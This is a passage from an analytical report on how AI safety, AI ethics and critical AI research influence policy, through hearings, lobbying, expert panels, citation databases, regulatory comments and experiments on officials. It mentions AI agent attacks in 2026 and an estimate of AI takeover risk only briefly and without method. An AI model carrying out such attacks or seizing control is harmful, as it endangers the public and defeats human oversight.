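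Leach concludes that senators adopted the industry's view of AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and tied to American values. She shows that they shared this view, but not always that they got it from the witnesses. For example, Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but the Nvidia executive she quotes using the same image did not testify until the third. She also looked for narratives that served the industry and did not count how often witnesses or senators challenged them.

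### Meetings and lobbying

Officials hear much of their advice in private. Any organisation can ask for a meeting, but companies have the money to ask more often and to employ people who know which official is drafting which clause. American lobbyists must disclose their clients, spending and subjects, but not each conversation, so their reports don't show how often an AI company met a particular official.

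The European Commission discloses its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 such meetings on AI in 2023, when the EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act. Industry had 84 of them (87%), including 10 with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one.

The group has an obvious view about what the answer should be, but anyone can check its count against the Commission's records. The count is harder to interpret, because much of industry consists of companies that use AI or fear its developers, and they did not all want the same law. Academics also advise the Commission through expert groups and commissioned studies, so one meeting understates their access. Even so, civil society groups that wanted to answer industry's objections would have had about one meeting for every seven that industry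 had.

The imbalance probably persists. The same group estimates that the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked on the EU's digital laws in 2025, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Neither figure separates AI safety, AI ethics and critical research.

### Expert panels

Governments can avoid some of this competition for access by asking a group of experts to summarise the research. The Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio led 96 experts in writing the early 2025 edition. Many of them were computer scientists, but they also included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and Raji. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel.

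The panel's remit was general-purpose AI, so it could consider bias in a chatbot but not software built only to schedule warehouse shifts. The panel could cite work that had not been peer reviewed if it judged the work to be original, influential and open about its methods and limits. This helps AI safety researchers, who publish a lot of their work as preprints.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel with a broader remit, covering the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. These rules favour researchers from countries that have few AI companies and send few witnesses to Washington.

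Expert groups can influence laws quite directly. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society who wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Margrethe Vestager, a commissioner, then strongly indicated that the EU would base its AI regulation on their work.

The International AI Safety Report gathers evidence and notes where experts already agree, but Rishi Bommasani, one of the 96 experts, argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that nobody has the job of bringing them to agreement. He wants NeurIPS to try, starting with a standing working group, a one-year track for papers that seek consensus, and debates with surveys of researchers' views.

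His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts chooses among the nominees for expertise and a balance of regions, institutions, disciplines and sexes. The authors decide by consensus rather than by vote, and they describe any remaining uncertainty using terms that each correspond to a fixed range of probability. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

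Bommasani expects people to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on policy and that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first. Researchers who disagree about a danger might still agree on how to measure it.

A more serious difficulty is that the IPCC's reports, according to critics, play down extreme possibilities, because their authors can most easily agree on expected outcomes with numbers attached. In AI, experts disagree most about the extremes, so a consensus process could leave officials with less warning of catastrophe than they get now. Critical researchers might also gain little. Bommasani's two sample topics are which model tests to trust and which models a law should cover, and conference participants could settle both without discussing whether an agency should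 use the model at all.

### When experts persuade governments

Political scientists call a network of professionals who influence policy an epistemic community. In Peter Haas's definition, officials recognise the network's expertise and its authority on a policy question, and its members share beliefs about causes and values, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI researchers and campaigners formed such a community and had already achieved a good deal, such as getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda. He worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he was not a detached observer. He also treated safety and ethics researchers as one community. The two groups have since fared quite differently, so the five conditions for influence that he takes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross are worth applying to each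 separately.

Experts have a better chance of influencing government when an issue is both prominent and uncertain, because officials then know that they need advice. Loss of control has fit that description well since the agent attacks of 2026. Discrimination fits it less well because officials who think they already understand the problem may see no reason to call ethics researchers, even though those researchers have firmer evidence that it is happening.

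Access to decision-makers and some understanding of what they want also matter. Ethics researchers had both under President Biden. Nelson ran the White House science office for a time, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Ethics researchers lost much of that access when the administration changed. Safety researchers have kept an institute in Britain and fellows in Washington, though the American testing centre still had no permanent head in November 2026.

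Cross uses "policy field coherence" to mean a combination of respected numbers, a subject that involves technical systems, and goals that suit the institutions concerned. Belfield's examples of respected numbers in 2020 were the extent of bias and the frequency of machine-learning errors, so AI ethics started with an advantage. But its goals did not suit the institutions. British ministers removed bias from the remit of the institute that tests models, and NIST asked its partners to reduce "ideological bias" instead. Research on hacking and weapons, by contrast, matches what security agencies already do.

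Timing has helped both communities. Experts have more influence early on, or while specialists are settling technical details. The first draft of the EU AI Act already covered several harms that ethics researchers study. Safety researchers worked on model testing early, and Britain took it up before most politicians had an opinion about it. This advantage is shrinking in the United States, where AI became an election issue in 2026. Belfield had warned that experts might lose influence as the subject became more political.

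Cross's last condition is that the experts seem credible and more united than their opponents. Safety advocates disagree about whether to pause AI development, and some have worked for the companies they want to regulate. On the other side, some engineers want fairer hiring software, while some critical researchers want employers to stop using it. But the experts' opponents are divided too, now that Anthropic has drafted a bill to regulate its own industry.

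AI safety currently does better on these conditions, mainly because of access and institutional fit. These two factors explain less than they seem to, because a community gains access partly by having been influential, and ministers who already care about security will find security researchers a good fit. Critical AI research may not belong in this framework, since many of its practitioners question whether officials should leave such decisions to experts.

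### Is advocacy the bottleneck?

Some safety advocates think their field already has enough research and too few people to deliver it. One version of this argument circulated widely among safety researchers in the summer of 2026. Its author runs a think tank that lobbies governments, and advised readers to discount the claim for that reason.

For years, researchers have recommended measures that governments have not required, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. One argument is that more papers would not help, because most of the relevant officials have never had a serious conversation about loss of control and need to hear the same message several times from independent people. But funders tend to regard a second group that visits the same ministry as a duplicate.

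The main number behind this complaint comes from a 2025 count of people working on AI governance in the United States, which found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The man who made the count ran an advocacy group that was losing its funding, and he left out its 10 staff. If all 10 were advocates, the ratio would fall to 3.1. He did not publish his list, and he classified people largely by job title, so Alstott would presumably count as a researcher even though he sent his licensing plan to 40 congressional staff.

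A ratio of researchers to advocates cannot by itself show that the balance is wrong. The man who counted them compared the field to a building site with several surveyors for every carpenter, but that comparison holds only if the research is already good enough to act on. Advocates can use one good study in many meetings, and an advocate without evidence may do harm.

Several readers of the 2026 argument doubted that. One said future systems might keep learning after release, in which case today's tests might not work on them and laws requiring those tests would miss the danger. The author answered that governments would learn whether the tests were adequate only by requiring them. This answer is fair for incident reports, which cost little and reveal failures, but less so for a rule that would commit a regulator to one kind of test.

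Others corrected the figures. The author had cited a Redwood researcher's estimate that a determined international effort could cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. The researcher replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and the 7% was changed to 19%. The author had also searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation for certain phrases and found that fewer than 1% mentioned existential risk. Another reader had a language model check them for any concern about losing control of AI, and it found such concern in 108, or 7%. The author accepted that the search had been too narrow, but noted that only about ten submissions mentioned extinction or anything comparable.

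Some evidence supports the author's view. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. New models may have contributed as much to this growth as advocates did. In Canada, a single campaigner reportedly persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a statement on superintelligence and prompted parliamentary hearings.

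The attack on Hugging Face came within weeks and complicated the argument, because it apparently got officials who had ignored years of briefings from advocates to respond within months. But the author had predicted that officials would use a crisis well only if someone had prepared them, and the commitments that followed dealt mostly with hacking, which officials already understood.

A professional lobbyist who agreed with most of the argument questioned its emphasis on what policymakers believe. The lobbyist wrote that American legislators need votes and money, and that safety advocates will never have as much money as the industry. A senator they have convinced in private may still vote the other way if her constituents don't care.

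## What citations in policy documents show

A committee report often lists the research its writers consulted, while a senator's private talk with an advocate usually leaves no public record. Many researchers who count citations in policy documents now use Overton, a database launched in 2019 by a London company of the same name.

### How Overton finds citations

Overton crawls the websites of many organisations and collects the documents they publish. Its software picks out text that looks like a reference, then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, for the title, source and year. If it finds a match, it records the work's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journals give their papers.

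Overton defines policy documents broadly, as those "written primarily for or by policymakers" and published by a policy-focused source. They include white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts, and reports from think tanks and campaigning organisations. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Governments had published 85.7% of them, intergovernmental organisations such as the World Bank 8.0%, and think tanks 6.0%.

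Think tanks matter more than that 6% suggests, because few government documents cite research. Overton found a scholarly reference in 4.7% of government documents and 31.0% of think tank documents. On these figures, think tanks wrote about a quarter of the documents that cite research, and governments wrote only about half. If a foundation funded both a laboratory and a think tank, and the think tank cited the laboratory's paper, Overton would record a policy citation even if nobody in government had read either document.

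The database also has gaps. English-language documents make up 67% of the total and contain 83% of the scholarly references. Asia, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented, partly because Overton's software works best on Western reference styles. The software also misses most references to works without a DOI, which would include many forum posts and company reports on AI. If a ministry cites a think tank report that Overton holds, Overton counts this separately, as one policy document citing another. These gaps could hide the influence of both safety researchers who post on forums and critical researchers who write for campaigning groups, and it isn't obvious which group's influence is undercounted more.

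In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) checked the database against what British academics had told their funders. Across 67,702 grants, the number of policy citations correlated at 0.42 with the number of policy influences grant holders reported (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is moderate support at best. Large grants tend to produce more papers and more meetings with officials, which would raise both numbers even if the papers had nothing to do with the influence. Adie also works for Overton.

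A missing citation is also weak evidence that research had no influence. Researchers may brief a minister directly or influence an organisation that officials trust, as the Council of Canadian Academies' *Scholarly Citations in Canadian Policy Documents* (2025) points out. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) suggests that climate research reaches legislation through scientific assessments, then policy briefs, then government reports. A ministry that relies on the International AI Safety Report may similarly cite the report but none of the experiments it describes.

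### Differences between disciplines

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, looked up 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 in the Overton database. Policy documents had cited 3.9% of them by June 2020. An earlier study using a rival database, Altmetric, found only 1.1% for a similar set of papers, according to Murat and colleagues. The measured share therefore depends as much on the database as on policymakers.

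The differences between fields are more interesting:

| Field | Papers with at least one policy citation |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% |
| Life and earth sciences | 6.0% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.7% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.6% |

A paper in the social sciences or humanities was thus about 13 times as likely to be cited in a policy document as one in mathematics or computer science. This counts against the view that policymakers generally prefer technical research. It might even suggest that critical AI research, which comes mostly from the social sciences and humanities, has an advantage over AI safety research.

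But these averages are a poor guide to AI. Much of the social science that policy documents cite is economics, and an economist's estimate of a tax's revenue has little in common with a sociologist's study of a welfare office. Much of Overton's collection is also about subjects such as health and the economy, so research on them has more chances to be cited.

Citation rates also vary with the type and age of a paper. Policy documents had cited 8% of review articles, which summarise the research on a question, but only 0.4% of conference papers. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which probably explains part of their low score. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019. Most papers on advanced AI are recent, and Fang and colleagues' data end more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

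Murat and colleagues found that policy documents about health and the economy were the most likely to cite research, while those about law were the least likely. If AI regulation follows the pattern for law, studies of every kind may influence it without being cited.

### Papers that cross disciplines

Interdisciplinary proposals did worse with Australian grant panels, but policy citations suggest that the boundaries between disciplines may not always hurt research that crosses them. *A large-scale validation of the relationship between cross-disciplinary research and its uptake* (Pinheiro, Vignola-Gagné and Campbell, 2021) examined whether papers from two of the EU's main research programmes, FP7 and Horizon 2020, were more likely to have a policy citation in Overton if they drew on several disciplines.

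One of Pinheiro and colleagues' two measures was the variety of disciplines among a paper's authors. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with some characteristic. Szomszor and Adie summarise the result as showing that cross-disciplinary research increases policy relevance. About 6% of the papers had at least one policy citation, according to a passage from the study quoted on Overton's blog.

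"Increases" is too strong for this kind of evidence. Subjects such as climate adaptation interest policymakers and also require several disciplines, so the subject might explain both the mixed team and the citation. The European Commission, which commissioned the study, funds cross-disciplinary research partly because it believes such research is more useful. The result may still be right, but it would be more convincing if it were repeated for research that the EU did not fund.

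The result is compatible with the Australian one. A welfare ministry may find a study of how caseworkers use fraud-detection software more useful than one that covers only the software's error rate, even if the first study had to get past a sceptical panel to be funded. Sceptical panels could even help produce the higher citation rate, because if they fund only the strongest interdisciplinary proposals, the resulting papers will be better than average.

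So boundaries can make it harder for a project to get funding without hurting its results later. But Pinheiro and colleagues' finding does not establish that papers combining AI safety and AI ethics do better, because two computer scientists could write such a paper, and a measure based on their disciplines would count it as work from a single field.

### Papers that only one party cites

Whether a paper gets cited depends on the reader as well as the paper itself. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, Science, 2025) compared the research cited by American congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party. Its main finding, as reported in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), was that the two sides cite largely different papers, with only 5% of the cited papers cited by both.

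That 5% needs a baseline, because a paper with only one policy citation can't be cited by both parties. Szomszor and Adie found that 58% of the papers from 2010 to 2014 in Overton had exactly one. If the same were true of the papers in the partisan comparison, the overlap could not exceed 42%. If each citation were also equally likely to come from either party, at least half of the remaining papers would be cited by both, for an overlap of at least 21%. The real baseline is probably lower, because committees and think tanks in one country produce only some of Overton's documents, so more papers would have just one citation from them. The parties may well cite very different papers, but the 5% figure doesn't mean that 95% of papers appeal to only one side.

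If AI research follows the same pattern, a change of majority could change which papers committees cite even if the research stays the same. After the Democrats' victory in November 2026, researchers should soon be able to check this. They would have to separate the effect of the new majority from that of the year's AI incidents, perhaps by comparing AI with subjects that were less in the news.

### What commenters send to regulators

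American agencies also receive research from the public. Before issuing a rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Agencies sometimes ask for comments before proposing anything. They keep the comments in a file called a docket.

Tran and colleagues found 40 federal dockets on AI, from 10 agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. The dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals, and removed duplicates from mass campaigns. That left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and sorted 26,540 of them by type, mostly with fixed rules, such as treating any web address ending in .gov as a government source. Just over half were to websites, a fifth to research articles, another fifth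 to government sources and the rest to law.

Longer comments naturally contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments from universities had 2.4 times as many as business comments of the same length, and those from civil society organisations had 2.3 times as many. The table gives the ratios for all citations and for two kinds of source, the latter calculated from the coefficients that Tran and colleagues published:

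| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business (baseline) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| University | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The paper gives two values for universities' citations of research articles, 7.84 in the text and 8.16 in a chart. The value in the text matches the published model, where the coefficient for universities (0.348) and the additional coefficient for research articles in university comments (1.711) add up to 2.059, and e^2.059 = 7.84. Several other values in the chart also differ slightly from the published coefficients, so the chart may come from another version of the model. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the chart's confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 14.6. It is harder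 to explain why the published model covers all 2,664 comments but only 26 of the 40 dockets. The other 14 may have received no qualifying comments.

Tran and colleagues set out to test the theory of information capture, in which companies win over a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material. They found little sign of this in the comments alone, since businesses cited fewer sources of every kind than any other group except individuals. Trade associations cited laws far more often than their member companies did, and the researchers suggest that the two divide the work.

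Tran and colleagues also think that businesses' thin evidence conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This is a fair criticism of any company that makes such calls, but the 709 business comments came from all sorts of firms. Companies also publish a lot of research on their own websites. If a developer cites its own technical report, the study's method may well count the report as a website rather than a research article. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the cited websites contain.

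Commenters of every kind cited themselves. Tran and colleagues counted a self-citation whenever a commenter cited its own organisation's website or a paper by someone who worked there. More than half of the 779 commenters analysed did so at least once, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

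A regulator should therefore check who wrote the sources cited in a comment, regardless of who sent it. But self-citation by a large university isn't always self-promotion, because it includes cases such as a law professor citing a computer scientist at the same university. Tran and colleagues say in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research, but their figures show the opposite. Universities' own papers made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. That difference rests on only 117 citations by businesses, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

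Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options in front of a decision-maker, because these groups cited every type of source fairly often. But citing many types of source doesn't show that a group widens the options. A group that wants a moratorium could cite ten papers, ten laws and ten news articles that all support one. To identify an honest broker, one would have to read the sources and check whether any of them support a different policy.

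### From a comment to a rule

These figures measure what people send to regulators, not what regulators use. A university may send 30 papers to an agency whose staff open none of them. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the submissions affected rules, because many of the dockets have not yet led to any.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, gives some idea of how large the gap might be. Love examined 854 federal rules on all subjects issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

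The two-thirds figure could mislead in either direction. A comment that persuaded an agency to keep a clause it had planned to drop would leave the text unchanged, and so would a comment that only praised the proposal. A change that follows a comment might have happened anyway, because a court ruling or the White House had already required it. Love also analyzes comments as a whole rather than the research they cite. An agency could accept a civil society group's suggestion for its legal argument and ignore all the studies in the footnotes.

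Other studies of American rulemaking have reached different conclusions about how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others in which agencies responded to the number and content of comments, and in which businesses had disproportionate influence. More recent studies of large sets of comments find at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the final rules contain. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, though they may remember themselves as more open to evidence than they were. If AI regulators feel the same way, researchers have some reason to send comments.

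### Preprints

Tran and colleagues could establish the publication status of 4,451 research citations in the comments, of which 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but the differences between groups were not significant after statistical adjustment. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 later passed peer review. Some of the others were too recent to have completed it.

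A paper can evidently be cited in a comment to a regulator without being peer reviewed, which is good news for AI safety researchers. The data can't show whether the lack of peer review makes the regulator less likely to trust the paper.

Tran and colleagues note that their figure nearly matches one from Suh and Byrne (2025), who studied the United States, the UK and EU, and South Korea. Tran and colleagues describe that figure as a rise in citations of preprints in AI policy documents from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The match is probably a coincidence. An earlier version of the study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), covers academic papers that contain the words "AI" and "policy", and states that it does not deal with official policy documents. It also measures the share of papers that cite at least one preprint from a particular server, whereas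 Tran and colleagues measured the share of all research citations that were to preprints. A paper with one preprint among its 60 references would count as a full paper in the first measure, but as only one citation in 60 in the second.

On that measure, the American share rose from 2.8% in 2015 to 50.4% in 2023, then fell to 37.8% in 2024. From 2015 to 2024, Europe's share rose from 4.8% to 38.4% and South Korea's from zero to 42.2%. Suh and colleagues link the American and European increases to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but they ran no statistical tests, and their text and tables are inconsistent for some years. Their search terms may also have caught many papers unrelated to government, because in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Researchers in that field routinely cite preprints. The figures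 are therefore reasonable evidence that preprints have become normal in academic writing about AI, but not that governments increasingly rely on them.

### Comparing AI safety, AI ethics and critical AI research

None of these studies separates citations to AI safety research from those to AI ethics or critical AI research. Someone could make that comparison with existing data, but simply looking up three lists of papers in Overton would give a misleading answer.

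The first difficulty would be deciding which papers belong in which group. Keywords alone aren't enough, because they brought many irrelevant papers into Roytburg and Miller's sample. People from all three fields should label a sample by hand and report how often they disagree. The sample should include preprints, books and reports as well as conference papers. The researchers should also search policy documents for titles and authors' names so that they don't miss works without a DOI.

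They should then match papers before comparing them. A 2019 paper has had longer to attract policy citations than a 2024 one, and review articles attract many more than conference papers, so each paper should be compared with papers of the same age and type in the other two groups. The matched papers should also have similar numbers of academic citations. Bornmann and colleagues found that climate papers with policy citations had significantly more academic citations on average than those without. If safety papers are better known among academics, that alone could give them more policy citations.

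Matching papers on academic citations also creates problems. Thirty citations may make a paper famous in sociology but not in machine learning, so researchers should compare each paper's rank within its own field. They should also count only the academic citations that came before the first policy citation, since academics may discover a paper through a government report. And if foundations make safety papers famous by paying for conferences and fellowships, matching will remove part of the advantage researchers might want to measure, so it would be sensible to publish the results with and without matching.

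The study would have to be large because policy citations are so rare. If policy documents cited 2% of safety papers and 1% of matched critical papers, researchers would need roughly 2,300 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 1.5% and 1%, they would need about 7,700 in each group. Roytburg and Miller's sample had only 6,442 safety and ethics papers combined. Szomszor and Adie's data point to the same difficulty. They looked for subjects in which policy documents had cited at least 250 papers from a given year, the minimum for a fair comparison between papers. Social science subjects reached that number 88% of the time, and computer science subjects only 28%.

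Researchers should report citations by governments separately from those by think tanks, and leave out citations where the same foundation paid for both the paper and the document citing it. Otherwise the study might mostly measure which field has more think tanks friendly to it.

The hardest part would be finding out why a document cites a paper. Two people who don't know which field the paper comes from could read the passage around each citation and record whether the writer uses the paper to justify a specific measure, gives it as background or disagrees with it. But the passage rarely shows whether officials had already made up their minds. Researchers would need earlier drafts to see whether the citation appeared before the decision or only in the published version. For a few dozen documents, they could also ask the officials who wrote them.

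## Experiments on whether officials take up research

Officials who explain why they cited a paper may misremember what changed their minds, but an experiment doesn't depend on their memory. Researchers randomly choose some officials to receive a study or briefing, then compare what they do with what officials who didn't receive it do. With enough officials in each group, chance is unlikely to explain a large difference, so the study or briefing probably caused it.

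### Emails about AI

The main experiment of this kind on AI policy is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. According to the researchers' account in The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff then counted clicks on links to further material, registrations for a webinar, and attendance at it.

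Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. The ethical and economic framings did equally well.

The 34% and 28% are relative increases, so their practical size depends on what share of control offices responded. If 10% did, stories would have drawn responses from 34 more offices per thousand emailed, and expert information from 28 more. If only 3% did, the gains would have been about ten and eight.

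The gap between stories and expert information is too small to mean much, since with a 10% base rate and three groups of equal size, it would be smaller than its standard error. But the result counts against the idea that officials need numbers before they will look at a technical subject.

Clicks also don't measure how legislators will vote. An aide may open a link out of curiosity, and a legislator who reads about Williams's arrest may still oppose any limit on facial recognition. A message can even attract attention while reducing support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that stories can weaken state legislators' support for childcare policies.

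The experiment also took place before AI was a major election issue. Offices engaged more with both kinds of message in states with less experience of AI policy. The researchers could not randomise that experience, but if novelty explains the difference, the same emails would probably get less engagement in 2026, when legislators hear about AI often.

The two framings might no longer be equally effective either. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) observe in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early American AI policymaking appeared bipartisan, and they study how that changed. The Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* describes research in which party alignments help explain which states adopt consumer protection rules for AI and which favour economic development. A Republican office that would once have opened an email about AI ethics may now see the subject as a Democratic cause.

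### Changing beliefs and winning sponsors

Other experiments have measured what officials think after they read the evidence. People often resist findings that conflict with their politics, and *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) tested whether American state and local policymakers do the same. In a national survey, Lee showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. The expert work he cites includes research on rent control and genetically engineered crops. The policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

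This is encouraging, but officials can change a survey answer without giving anything up. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores. The officials had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a study had found.

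On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They would give up more for large studies than for small ones, and large studies also changed their estimates more. About a quarter did not change their estimates, but as a group they showed no tendency to dismiss unwelcome results.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, measured legislators' public support for real bills. He worked for a state legislature's bipartisan Veterans Caucus and briefed legislators one at a time on randomly chosen bills, which let him compare their support for those bills with their support for the rest. He told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 legislators in an unnamed Southern state and prepared briefings on 16 bills.

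Briefings raised cosponsorship by 60% over its usual rate. One briefing criticised a bill because of a drafting mistake, and legislators who heard it were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. So legislators responded to the content of the briefings, and were not just doing a visitor a favour.

The briefings led legislators already inclined to support a bill to cosponsor it, but did not persuade those inclined against it. Information had the largest effect on legislators who were similar to its source. Cosponsoring a bill is easier than getting it passed, so a 60% rise in cosponsors could leave the law unchanged.

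### Connecting researchers with offices

Zelizer briefed legislators himself. In Congress, a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asks offices what they are working on and finds researchers who can help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that a pilot with ten congressional offices produced 79 requests for evidence on children and young people. The pilot had no control group, so the team then ran a trial. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the team randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive this help or go without it.

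*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) found that staff in the offices that received help placed more value afterwards on research for understanding issues. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the programme also affected the use of research in legislation.

However, a bill can mention research that did not influence it. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, studied congressional staff and the scientists who spend a year working with them as fellows. They found that offices most often use science to support positions they already hold. The trial may have increased this symbolic use along with the other kinds.

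Some of the same researchers tried a cheaper version on state legislators. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, assigned 3,034 members of health committees to receive fact sheets during the pandemic and 1,016 to receive none. Academics sent each legislator in the first group up to 75 emails over about a year, on subjects legislative staff had been asking about, and answered any replies themselves.

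Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and used research language. They used technical terms, such as the names of statistical methods, in 67% more posts, but wrote 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. The researchers found these posts by searching for set phrases, so posts that misused a statistic could also have been counted. Each fact sheet led to about two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify.

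### Changing what governments do

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment is the best evidence that research can change a policy. In late 2016 they studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were at a convention before starting new terms. They randomly invited 881 of them to a session on letters that remind people to pay taxes. An instructor presented trials showing that the letters work and gave each mayor a short printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

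About 32% of the control municipalities did. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect of an invitation was closer to four points, which is the figure an organisation planning such sessions would want to know.

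Tax officials in the municipalities whose mayors attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the mayors evidently passed the information on. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation from the same trusted organisers, without the research, would have worked as well.

American cities had even better reasons to act on the trials studied in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024). Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team on 73 trials of small changes to letters, emails and other messages. One trial tested a simpler letter asking drivers to pay overdue traffic fines. City staff helped design the messages, legal and communications staff could object before the trials began, and each city saw results from its own residents. Two to six years later, DellaVigna and colleagues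 asked the cities whether they were using the new wording.

The cities had adopted it after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The table shows how that share varied.

| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit / no benefit or a negative effect | 30% / 25% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| City contact still in the job / gone | 33% / 19% |
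| Larger city / smaller city | 32% / 22% |
| Message the city already sent / new message | 67% / 12% |

Whether a city used a trial's results depended mainly on whether it had already been sending the message before the trial, and little on whether the trial had succeeded. Staff only needed to change the wording of an existing message, but somebody had to find the time and staff to keep sending a new one, and usually nobody did.

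Cost is an unlikely explanation, because emails and texts are nearly free and the gap was about as large for them as for paper. DellaVigna and colleagues also found the same pattern when they compared trials within a city, so the gap did not arise because well-run cities send more letters. They could not randomise which messages already existed, though, so some other difference between the trials may account for part of the gap.

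Before publication, 118 researchers, government workers and others predicted the results. On average, they expected existing messages to have an 11-point advantage, but the actual advantage was 55 points. They also expected effect size to matter more than it did.

The finding on effect size is uncertain. With only about 24 trials in each third, the 21-point gap in adoption between the trials with the largest effects and those with the smallest has a margin of error of roughly 25 points. Strong results may have made adoption considerably more likely, but 73 trials were too few to show it. When cities had tested several versions of a message and adopted one, they chose the most effective version in five cases out of six. Evidence thus seems to have influenced which wording a city used much more than whether it sent a message at all.

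City employees said much the same when DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would help them adopt successful messages. They ranked having their leaders make adoption a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

### What moved officials

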